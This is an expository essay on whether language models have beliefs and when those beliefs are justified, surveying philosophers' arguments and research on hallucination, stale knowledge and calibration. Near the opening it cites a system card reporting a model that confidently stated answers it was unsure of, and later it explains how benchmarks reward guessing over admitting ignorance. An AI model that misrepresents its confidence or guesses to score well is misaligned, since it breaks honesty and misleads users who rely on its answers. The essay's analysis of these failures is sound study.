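# Whether neural networks have beliefs, and when those beliefs are justified

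## What a language model is and what belief and justification mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People describe these systems as they describe one another, saying that a model knows French, thinks the bug is in the login code, or is deluded about a court case. The companies that build them do the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that in a surprising number of cases the model "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". Read literally, that sentence means that a statistical model has a state of mind and that its words can misrepresent that state.

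Philosophers of mind ask what it takes to have beliefs at all. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask when a belief is justified. Neither group can make much progress on these questions for language models without understanding roughly how the models work.

### How a language model works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection carries a number, its weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. In a language model the input is text cut into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The output is a probability for every token in that vocabulary:

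*P*(token *i* | token 1, token 2, …, token *i* − 1)

A language model calculates the probability that a particular token comes at position *i*, given all the tokens before it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. Software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A long answer takes hundreds of these rounds.

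Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens according to how relevant they are. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this mixing links "it" to the class rather than the student. These lists are the network's internal activity, and they are where researchers look for beliefs inside a model.

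The weights come from training, which has two stages. In the first, pre-training, developers run the network over trillions of words of text and score its prediction at every position. The usual score, the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If *p* was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if *p* was 0.01, it is about 4.6. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The loss measures how well the network predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. Predicting true statements therefore lowers the loss only to the extent that people wrote true things.

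Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 5 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models, after removing duplicates and filtering the data. The data ends at May 2026, a date called the model's knowledge cutoff.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations, and then on people's rankings of its responses, to make helpful, honest and harmless replies more likely. Pre-training and post-training adjust the same weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. The model has access to what a user tells it only as text in the current conversation.

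A model's input text matters more now that developers deploy models as agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. The surrounding software checks the model's output for commands, such as a web search or an instruction to run a program. It executes each command and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent can therefore look up and output a fact that was not in its training data.

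Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model believes nothing because it predicts tokens. The inference overlooks post-training, which optimises the network for things other than prediction, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Their argument leaves open whether anything inside a trained model counts as a belief, which depends partly on what "belief" means.

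### Belief, credence and justification

A proposition is what a sentence says, and it can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", two sentences that express the same proposition. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. People can also hope, doubt or fear the same proposition, so philosophers class belief as one of several "propositional attitudes". People can believe something without consciously thinking about it at the time. For example, most adults believe that they have heads but rarely think about it.

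On most accounts, belief differs from other attitudes in the role it plays. Beliefs typically arise from evidence and dispose the believer to act as if the proposition were true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, note that the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on permissive theories or in a derivative sense, and that language models challenge this practice.

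Belief in this sense is all or nothing. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone might have a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow without believing outright that it will. A model's token probabilities are probabilities of wordings, so they should not be read as its credences. For example, a model may divide its probability between "Ulaanbaatar" and the older spelling "Ulan Bator", although both name the same city and complete the same proposition.

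Truth depends on how things are, whether or not anyone can tell. If a coin lands heads and rolls down a drain unseen, it is still true that it landed heads. A belief is justified when the believer holds it properly by some epistemic standard. A belief can therefore be true but unjustified, or justified but false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who flips a coin and is confident, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. If it does, his belief was true, but it was a lucky guess and therefore unjustified.

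Lucky guesses are the standard reason for thinking that knowledge requires more than true belief. On the traditional analysis, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, challenged this analysis with an example in which Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he is right only by accident, so he does not know it. Most epistemologists agree that Smith lacks knowledge, but no repair of the analysis has won general agreement.

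The same story contains a justified belief that is false. Smith is justified in believing that Jones will get the job because the president told him so. Gettier assumed that a justified belief can be false. Good evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion, and a person who believes the conclusion on that evidence has made no epistemic mistake.

In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, but she ignores it and forms the belief because a black cat crosses the street. Philosophers say she has propositional justification, meaning good enough grounds for the proposition, but lacks doxastic justification because she does not base her belief on those grounds. This difference matters a good deal for language models, since a network's training data may have contained good sources for a sentence and the network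 may still have produced the sentence without relying on them.

Epistemologists disagree about what makes a belief justified. Evidentialists hold that it must fit the believer's evidence, while process reliabilists hold that it must come from a process that tends to yield a high proportion of true beliefs. Three standards recur when the subject is a language model. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are true. Grounding is a belief's dependence on evidence that supports it. Reliability is the share of true beliefs among those that a given process produces. (How words come to mean anything in the first place is a separate problem, called semantic grounding.)

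### Four sample answers

Suppose a user asks a language model four questions and gets a short, fluent, unhedged answer to each. The answers look alike but came about in very different ways.

When asked for the capital of Mongolia, the model correctly outputs "Ulaanbaatar". Its training data contain many atlases, news reports and quiz books that repeat this fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a mathematical study of errors after pre-training, found no statistical reason for pre-training to produce invented answers about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data.

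Suppose one obituary in the training data gives the birthday of a village organist, and no other text mentions her. When asked for the date, the model outputs a day and a month. It may have retained the date from the obituary, or it may have produced a date in the usual format that is almost certainly wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a real case of the second kind in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

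Birthdays follow no pattern. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and nothing else a network learns about language helps it pick the right one. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported. After pre-training, a network's hallucination rate on a type of fact like this should be at least the fraction of those facts in the training data that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday questions.

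Post-training could in principle teach the model to output "I don't know" in these cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage it. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" however small *p* is, as long as it is above zero.

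Anne Hidalgo left office as mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. According to Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data for Claude Fable 5 run only to January 2026. If someone now asks that model who the mayor of Paris is, and it answers "Anne Hidalgo" from its weights alone, the answer is false, though it matches texts that were accurate when they were written.

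A model's confidence may not indicate that a fact has changed since its training cutoff. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) collected 3,511 questions about posts and ownerships that change hands, such as heads of government and football coaches, and tested ways to detect which facts had changed since a model's cutoff. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, methods based on uncertainty, correctness or consistency scored between 0.49 and 0.56. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the network's internal activity, scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The networks' internal activity therefore carried information about which answers were likely to be stale that the usual measures of confidence did not capture. The six models tested had cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, and are older and smaller than today's leading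 systems.

Web search mostly corrects a model's outdated answers when the question is direct, but it is less reliable when a request depends on a fact without mentioning it. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) gave eight leading models a search tool and tested them on recent changes with both kinds of request. A direct question asked whether Anne Hidalgo was currently serving as mayor of Paris. An indirect request asked for a list of municipal leaders in major European capitals who could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. For people who had left office, accuracy was a median of 15 points lower on the indirect requests, even when the models ran at high reasoning effort. For people who had died, the gap was 27.5 points. Many of the failures occurred because the agent never searched for the relevant fact.

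When asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered that they may develop arthritis. This is a popular misconception that many texts repeat. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which reports the answer, calls such outputs imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are highly likely given the training text. The paper's 817 questions were written to provoke them. The best model tested was truthful on 58 per cent, against 94 per cent for a human participant. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if better imitators also imitate mistakes better. These results come from older models. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which post-training reduced the repetition of common misconceptions, and a current assistant may well answer the knuckle question correctly. The example therefore stands for any widespread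 errors that models still repeat.

*HALoGEN* (2025) traces individual hallucinated facts back to pre-training text and sorts them by whether that text contained the correct fact, an incorrect one (or a true one taken out of context), or neither. The knuckle answer has an incorrect source. A wrong date for the organist is an error despite a correct source, since the obituary had the right date. The answer about the mayor fits this scheme badly, because its source was correct until the facts changed.

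### Two questions

We can ask whether the model believes the proposition in each of these answers or merely produces a sentence that expresses it. If the model does believe it, we can also ask whether the belief is justified. These questions are separate, since William believes without justification that his coin will land tails, and a printed encyclopedia is full of well-supported sentences but has no beliefs. They are easy to confuse because a wrong answer about a birthday invites people to complain both that the model "doesn't really know anything" and that it should not have been so sure.

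Doxastic justification is a property of beliefs, so the question of whether a language model has beliefs comes first. If it has none, it cannot hold them well or badly, and we can only ask whether its answer "Ulaanbaatar" has good support, as we would ask of a sentence in an encyclopedia.

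## The view that language models have no beliefs

The shortest argument that language models have no beliefs is that developers train them to predict tokens, so they only predict tokens and therefore believe nothing. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025), a book defending the claim that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans, quotes several versions of this argument from journalists and AI researchers, including a description of language models as "spicy autocomplete".

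Cappelen and Dever argue that predicting tokens doesn't make a language model just a token predictor, any more than playing basketball makes Michael Jordan just a basketball player. A sceptic could add that token prediction explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to show this, and that the claim begs the question if "everything" leaves out understanding and answering questions. The second reply isn't enough, because a sceptic can describe the behaviour neutrally, as producing certain strings of text, and hold that nothing else needs explaining. The sceptic would still have to show that token prediction explains why the model produces those strings.

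This inference is the redescription fallacy, and Millière and Buckner give evidence that it fails even for grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model has to give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. When researchers erased information about grammatical number from a network's internal activity, it became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. The network had been using that information, although its training objective did not include grammar, but keeping track of plurals is still far from having beliefs.

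Facts about training can still count against a model having beliefs if we add a premise about what belief requires, and each of the sceptics below supplies one. They mean belief in the full sense in which people have beliefs. Most of them accept that it is often convenient to speak more loosely of what a model "thinks".

### Checking claims against the world

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguishes the bare model, which takes in tokens and returns probabilities, from the systems developers build around it. A bare model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". In all three cases it calculates what usually comes next, even though a reader sees a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and part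 of a nursery rhyme.

Shanahan concludes that knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A person who makes the second claim can look at a map, ask someone or argue the point. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately in the light of evidence from the world.
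2. A bare model calculates likely continuations of text and has no access to anything outside the text against which to check them.
3. A simple chatbot is a bare model plus software that manages the turns of a conversation, which adds no means of checking.
4. Therefore neither a bare model nor a simple chatbot has beliefs about the world.

Shanahan does not think post-training makes much difference to whether a language model has beliefs. He imagines a divisive politician, Boris Frump. A base model might continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an obscenity, while a model trained on people's ratings might continue with "well-known politician". He thinks the trained model still gives likely continuations, but skewed towards those raters approve of.

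Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies saying that systems built on language models could never have beliefs, as some readers had thought. He is asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it originally belongs to situations in which someone finds something out and then acts differently. A simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot, look inside and report whether it is full of water. But he accepts that the word needs fewer caveats as developers add vision, then actions such as retrieving web pages and running code, and finally a real or simulated body.

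The agents of 2026 have many of these capacities. An agent repairing a program can run it, read the error message and change the code. The error message depends on what the program does, not on what the model wrote about it beforehand, so reading the message is fairly close to looking in the pot. Premise 3 is false of such an agent, so Shanahan's argument no longer shows that the agent lacks beliefs, although it still applies to the model on its own.

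A model's weights stay fixed while an agent works, so what the agent finds out is stored in the text of the task. An agent that has just read that Anne Hidalgo left office can name her successor, but in a new conversation the same model may still name Hidalgo as mayor if it does not search. So if anything has an up-to-date belief about the mayor of Paris, it is the whole system of model, software and accumulated text, and it may have that belief only for as long as the text lasts. Agents also use their access to the world unevenly, as Phukan and colleagues found with indirect requests.

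Giving a language model extra inputs, such as images, does not by itself settle whether it has beliefs either. Shanahan points out that a model that outputs "This is a picture of a dog" may be responding to the kennel in the picture.

Cappelen and Dever also attack premise 1. They say that many people are dogmatic and update badly, yet have beliefs. This misses Shanahan's point, because he requires the ability to update, which dogmatic people generally have. Their other reply is better. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn a marble at random. It gave 99.9 per cent confidence that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, it lowered the figure to zero. Cappelen and Dever argue that being told something is a way of encountering facts, and that a listener who doubts one piece of testimony can check it against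 more testimony. If they are right, even a chatbot without tools has some of the access that it lacks according to premise 3.

### Words without things

That reply assumes that a model's words are about marbles. How words become connected to the things they are about is the problem of semantic grounding, and some sceptics think that a system trained only on text cannot make that connection.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nobody can learn meaning from the form of words alone. They imagine a hyper-intelligent octopus that listens in on two English speakers through an underwater cable. It learns to predict one speaker's replies very accurately, but it has never observed the things they discuss and could not pick them out if it met them. A person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary would be in a similar position, since every definition leads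 only to more words. Bender and Koller were writing about meaning, but a sceptic about belief can extend their argument:

1. To have a belief about Paris, a system needs a word or an internal state that refers to Paris.
2. Words and internal states refer to things only through a suitable connection to those things, and connections to other words are not enough.
3. Training on text gives a model connections between words and nothing else.
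4. Therefore a model trained only on text has no beliefs about Paris, or about anything else that words describe.

Many current models also train on images, so this argument does not strictly apply to them. The main reply, which does not depend on images, comes from externalism about meaning, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the history of the word's use. Saul Kripke held that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of speakers that goes back to an initial naming, which is how we can talk about Plato even though nobody alive has met him.

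The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen apply this to language models, using an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) adapt in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, even though she believes nothing else about him and could not recognize him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer in the same way, because the words in its training data already have histories of meaningful use. On this view, premise 3 is false because training on text connects a model to Paris through the people who saw Paris and wrote about it.

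Externalism may explain how a language model's words refer to things, but words can refer without their source having beliefs. The word "Paris" in a printed encyclopedia refers to Paris, although the encyclopedia has no beliefs. The externalist reply therefore removes an objection to the view that language models have beliefs, without showing that they do.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière offer a reply that concerns internal states as well as words. Millière and Buckner summarise it, starting from the idea that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose flies usually trigger some state in a frog's brain and bees occasionally do. If the state represented whatever triggered it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Many philosophers therefore say that a state represents what it has the function of detecting, and that it gets this function from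 a history of selection, through evolution or learning. On this view, if the frog's state has the function of detecting flies, it is mistaken when a bee triggers it.

Pre-training selects internal states because they help predict tokens, a function that seems to concern only language. Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can add a function that concerns the world. When people rate factually accurate answers more highly, training keeps the internal states that contribute to accuracy. On their account, a text-only model could represent Paris, while a model with a camera could fail to represent anything outside itself if its training had not selected for states that do.

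Whether training on human ratings gives a model the function of tracking truth depends on what the ratings select for. A rater who believes that cracking knuckles causes arthritis will reward an answer that repeats it. Such training favours answers that raters approve of, as Shanahan said of post-training, even when the raters are wrong. The case for a truth-tracking function is stronger when the scores don't depend on opinion, as when developers train a model on mathematics problems with known solutions.

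### Meaning and intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a speaker can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. They deny that a word's history is enough. Kripke himself required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Their argument has two premises:

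1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions.
2. Language models do not have such intentions.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support premise 1 with the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this and assumes that is what she means. Most people would still judge that what Sita said was false, which suggests that her intention fixed the meaning of "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so something about the speaker has to tie it to one set of conventions.

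Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is about meaning, but it also gives two reasons to doubt that models have beliefs. First, if the output "Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia" expresses no proposition, it cannot express a belief. Second, in defending premise 2, they argue that models lack the beliefs from which such intentions would arise. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers where the F train stops, and this belief leads her to recommend it. A model, they say, has only stored information about which tokens go together, and no memories of Jackson Heights to consult.

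A speaker can have the kind of intention they mean without being able to state it or even having the concept of meaning. An implicit intention, as they define it, is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, so Sita has one if her concept of the flying mammal explains why she said "bat". They give several reasons why a model lacks even this. The software that cuts text into tokens does not follow the boundaries between units of meaning. The token "bat" receives the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. And training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model had would be about tokens.

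These reasons are weaker than the argument for premise 1. The token "bat" starts with the same numbers every time, but a transformer revises them, so by the later layers "bat" can have quite different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. The point about training is the redescription fallacy again. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition, whether a model has implicit intentions depends on which internal representations it has and whether they drive its output. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find this out, because they can't infer it from the training objective alone.

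Other philosophers reject premise 1. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of Kripke's intention, since developers build models to carry on existing patterns of use. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to photocopiers, because a photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the copier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves the meaning of the original, whereas a model responds only to statistics. They imagine a community whose language has all the same strings as English but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so the meanings would have made no difference to it. An externalist can accept all of this, because on that view two identical systems, including two people, can mean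 different things by the same words if the words have different histories.

### Belief and the norm of truth

A person who supposes for the sake of argument that it will rain has made no mistake if the day stays dry. A person who believes that it will rain has. Philosophers often express this difference by saying that belief aims at truth, or that truth is the norm of belief. The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman uses this literature to argue that, on some widely held views, language models cannot have beliefs. In outline:

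1. A state is a belief only if a norm such as truth applies to it.
2. Given how language models are built, no such norm applies to their states.
3. Therefore language models have no beliefs.

Not everyone accepts premise 1, and Hernandez Flowerman distinguishes three positions on it. Some philosophers deny that belief has any norm. Others, whom Hernandez Flowerman calls "mere constitutivists", accept that it has one, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, much as a move counts as chess only if the rules of chess apply to it. Normativists hold that the norm has more force than that. Hernandez Flowerman argues that either of the last two positions rules out both beliefs and intentions in language models. If so, a defender of machine belief would have to deny that belief has a norm.

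The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which has to mean that truth is not a standard for the system itself. If it meant only that nobody holds models to a standard of truth, it would be false, because users do so every time they complain about a wrong answer. Being open to such complaints is not enough for belief either, since users hold encyclopedias to the same standard. Emma Borg makes a similar argument about assertion. In a passage that Cappelen and Dever quote, she writes that "the norm of LLM outputs is plausibility not truth". She concludes that the outputs are meaningful but are not assertions.

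Cappelen and Dever reply that a model can acquire aims from its training. A heart has the function of pumping blood because evolution favoured hearts that did so, and training likewise keeps the weights that score well. Most of the people who wrote the training text were trying to say true things, so Cappelen and Dever infer that a network trained to produce similar text also aims at truth. They do not think hallucinations show otherwise, because people are often wrong too.

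The analogy with the heart supports the claim that models have aims, but it gives less support to the claim that truth is one of them. A network that repeats a popular misconception has succeeded by the standard of pre-training, which fits Borg's description better than Cappelen and Dever's. Post-training for accuracy gives Cappelen and Dever a better case, with the same strengths and weaknesses as Mollo and Millière's.

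Norms other than truth might also matter. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, ask whether language models are subject to norms of coherence, such as the norm against believing both a proposition and its negation. A system could satisfy this norm while being wrong about nearly everything, so evidence of coherence would not answer a sceptic who thinks that belief must aim at truth.

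### Belief talk as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that the outputs of chatbots are literally meaningless, but proposes that people who use them are playing a game of make-believe in which the outputs mean something. On this account, the millions of people who say that a chatbot told them something or thinks something need not be confused, even if the sceptics are right.

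Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to parody a psychotherapist. It turned users' statements into questions and asked how things made them feel. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum called this kind of reaction delusional thinking. Mallory doubts that it was, because if the secretary had believed that the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like someone who cries at a play and would prefer not to have a colleague watching.

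Make-believe can also teach people things. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites listeners to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where the town is. Mallory thinks that people learn from pocket calculators in a similar way, by treating the marks on the display as answers to their questions. How far to trust a chatbot then depends on how it works and what data it uses, as with any instrument. His thesis is about the meaning of outputs, but it extends easily to belief. "The model thinks the bug is in the login code" would be true within the make-believe, and useful because it directs a programmer to that code.

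Cappelen and Dever object that using a chatbot does not look like pretending. People who are pretending will admit it when pressed, whereas people who say that Claude answered their question stand by the claim. Pretending takes effort, so people stop after a while, but nobody takes a break from treating a chatbot's output as answers. People can also choose what to pretend. When a stick breaks in a pretend sword fight, the children can decide that the sword has broken or that it is still whole. Users have no such choice when a chatbot produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain". They never decide to treat it as a question about Hitchcock films or a claim about the fifteenth century.

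The points about effort and freedom also apply to calculators, since nobody tires of reading "4" as four or feels free to read it as seven. It seems more natural to conclude that reading a calculator involves no make-believe than to say, as a fictionalist could, that some make-believe is effortless and fixed. If it involves none, Mallory loses his best comparison. The point about retraction is harder for him to answer, because it concerns what users sincerely think.

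Users who sincerely attribute beliefs to chatbots can still be wrong, so a sceptic can give up fictionalism and say that these users are mistaken. Cappelen and Dever's objections therefore count against Mallory's account of users but do not show that models have beliefs. To show that, they would also have to claim that what users say about chatbots is good evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest version of this claim, arguing that everyday practice gives a defeasible reason to attribute beliefs to language models if belief makes few metaphysical demands, while urging more caution about consciousness. A sceptic who thinks that belief requires communicative intentions or an aim at truth will deny that its demands are so few.

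## The view that belief is a pattern in behaviour

These sceptics think a believer needs something like access to the world, communicative intentions or an aim at truth. Other philosophers require much less. They think a system has a belief if it behaves, or would behave, roughly as someone with that belief does, so we don't have to look inside the system to find out.

### Predicting a system by its beliefs

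In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that even a thermostat has beliefs. In his account, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. When it believes the room is too cold, it turns on the heating.

McCarthy's test allows us to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person" (quoted in Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). He did not mean that a machine such as a thermostat has an inner life. An ascription can also pass the test but be useless, since anyone who can see how a thermostat works can predict its behaviour without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy therefore thought that belief talk was most useful for machines whose workings are hard to see.

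The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned a similar idea into a theory of belief. Suppose someone wants to predict a chess computer's next move. They could try to calculate it from the circuits or the program, but it is much quicker to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will do what makes sense given both. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour this way, and its beliefs are the ones we have to ascribe to it to get the predictions right. "The model believes that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia" is therefore true if that belief belongs to the set of beliefs and goals that best predicts what the model does.

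Unlike Mallory, who treats such sentences as make-believe, Dennett thought they could be literally true. Shevlin (2026) explains in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that Dennett held that the intentional stance works because it picks out "real patterns" in the world, which someone who described only the circuits would miss.

Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism. Roughly, Lederman and Mahowald say that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. To explain it well, the hypothesis must be sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predict accurately in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never occur. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is simple, but it wrongly predicts that an apple on a table will try to get off. When a person buys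 a cup of coffee, a desire for coffee explains the purchase far more simply than cell biology does and loses little accuracy.

### Belief as a set of dispositions

A person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so when asked, avoid buying them and think a little less of a friend who wears them. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel holds that the belief consists entirely of tendencies like these. He compares belief to extraversion. Extraverts have brains that make them sociable, but they count as extraverts because of how they act and react, and a creature with very different insides could be one too. He calls the view superficialism because it makes belief depend only on relatively observable facts, and he classes Dennett's theory as another version.

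Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among the relevant facts, such as a feeling of revulsion at the sight of the dungarees. In his sense of "belief", a system with no experiences could at best be an in-between case of a believer. He doubts that researchers will agree any time soon on whether AI systems are conscious, so he proposes a separate term, "belief\*", for the same pattern without the experiences. In outline, a language model believes\* that p if:

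- it consistently outputs p, or text to the same effect, when someone asks about p directly;
- it often does so when p is relevant to something else it is producing;
- it rarely outputs denials of p, claims of ignorance about p, or denials of what obviously follows from p;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from p and its other beliefs\* when they matter to the text;
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against p.

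In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one reply it first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. In other replies it was simply right or wrong. ChatGPT 4.5 was just as inconsistent about whether waffles are better than eggs. Schwitzgebel concludes that these models probably had no beliefs\* on those subjects, although models are consistent enough about Paris being the capital of France to believe\* that.

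By the same conditions, a current model very probably believes\* that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so it had no belief\* about the date, not even a false one. Facts about who holds an office are harder to classify. The agents that Phukan and colleagues tested handled direct questions about these facts better than requests that merely depended on them, so the agents came closer to meeting the first condition than the second. Schwitzgebel recommends ascribing a belief\* whenever the ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand, so he would not look for a sharp line here.

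Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned part of this account into a measurement. They asked models questions in sets of three, such as whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings. When a model answered yes to the first two, they counted it as coherent if it also answered yes to the third. They found no clear trend across models, though the lightweight Claude Instant 1.2 was both the most accurate and the most coherent. They take the results as evidence that models can exhibit consistent beliefs in this behavioural sense, but they warn that answering questions is only a limited indication of belief. Their method added a further limitation. They set the models to give the most probable answer every time and used one fixed answer per question, so a model that wavered between yes and no would have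 appeared consistent.

### Two arguments that language models qualify

Lederman and Mahowald spend the first half of their paper showing how much one can explain without crediting models with beliefs, by comparing them to photocopiers. They then look for something the comparison cannot explain. They told GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an entirely new name for them and give only true facts. It produced "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Probably nobody had ever used that name for him, so its reference could not have come from the training data. In a variation, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and then names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

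Perhaps the reference comes from some other human intention. The raters in post-training might supply it, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that base models could do the task too. The developers might supply it, but then the same model would produce meaningful text if one team built it as a chatbot and not if another team wanted it only for measuring sentence probabilities. The user might supply it, but the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random generator had produced the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising candidate. A theory that relies on readers still has to explain why words that the wind draws in sand mean nothing, although a reader can understand them.

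Lederman and Mahowald think it is simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This hypothesis also predicts how the model will answer further questions about her. If interpretationism is correct, behaviour that such a hypothesis explains well is direct evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that it is rational to give interpretationism some credence, not that it is correct. Anyone who gives it some credence, they argue, should become more confident that language models have beliefs.

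It is hard to say from one transcript how much more confident we should be. Someone who makes up a pseudonym for Robespierre has him in mind from the start. Researchers could test whether the same is true of a model by stopping it just after it produces the new name and generating the rest many times. If Starlight were Robespierre in some runs and Marie Curie in others, the model would not have intended the name for anyone when it produced it, and the facts that followed would determine whom the name referred to.

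Cappelen and Dever's main argument does not depend on any theory of what belief is. They begin with the plain observation that people ask ChatGPT questions and it answers them. The part of the argument that concerns belief runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT reliably and correctly answers questions on many topics.
2. Anything that does this knows things about those topics.
3. Anything that knows something believes it.
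4. Therefore ChatGPT has beliefs.

They also extend the network in other directions. They argue that answering a question is an action, that actions come from intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full agent with a mind much like ours. They use "belief" in its ordinary sense.

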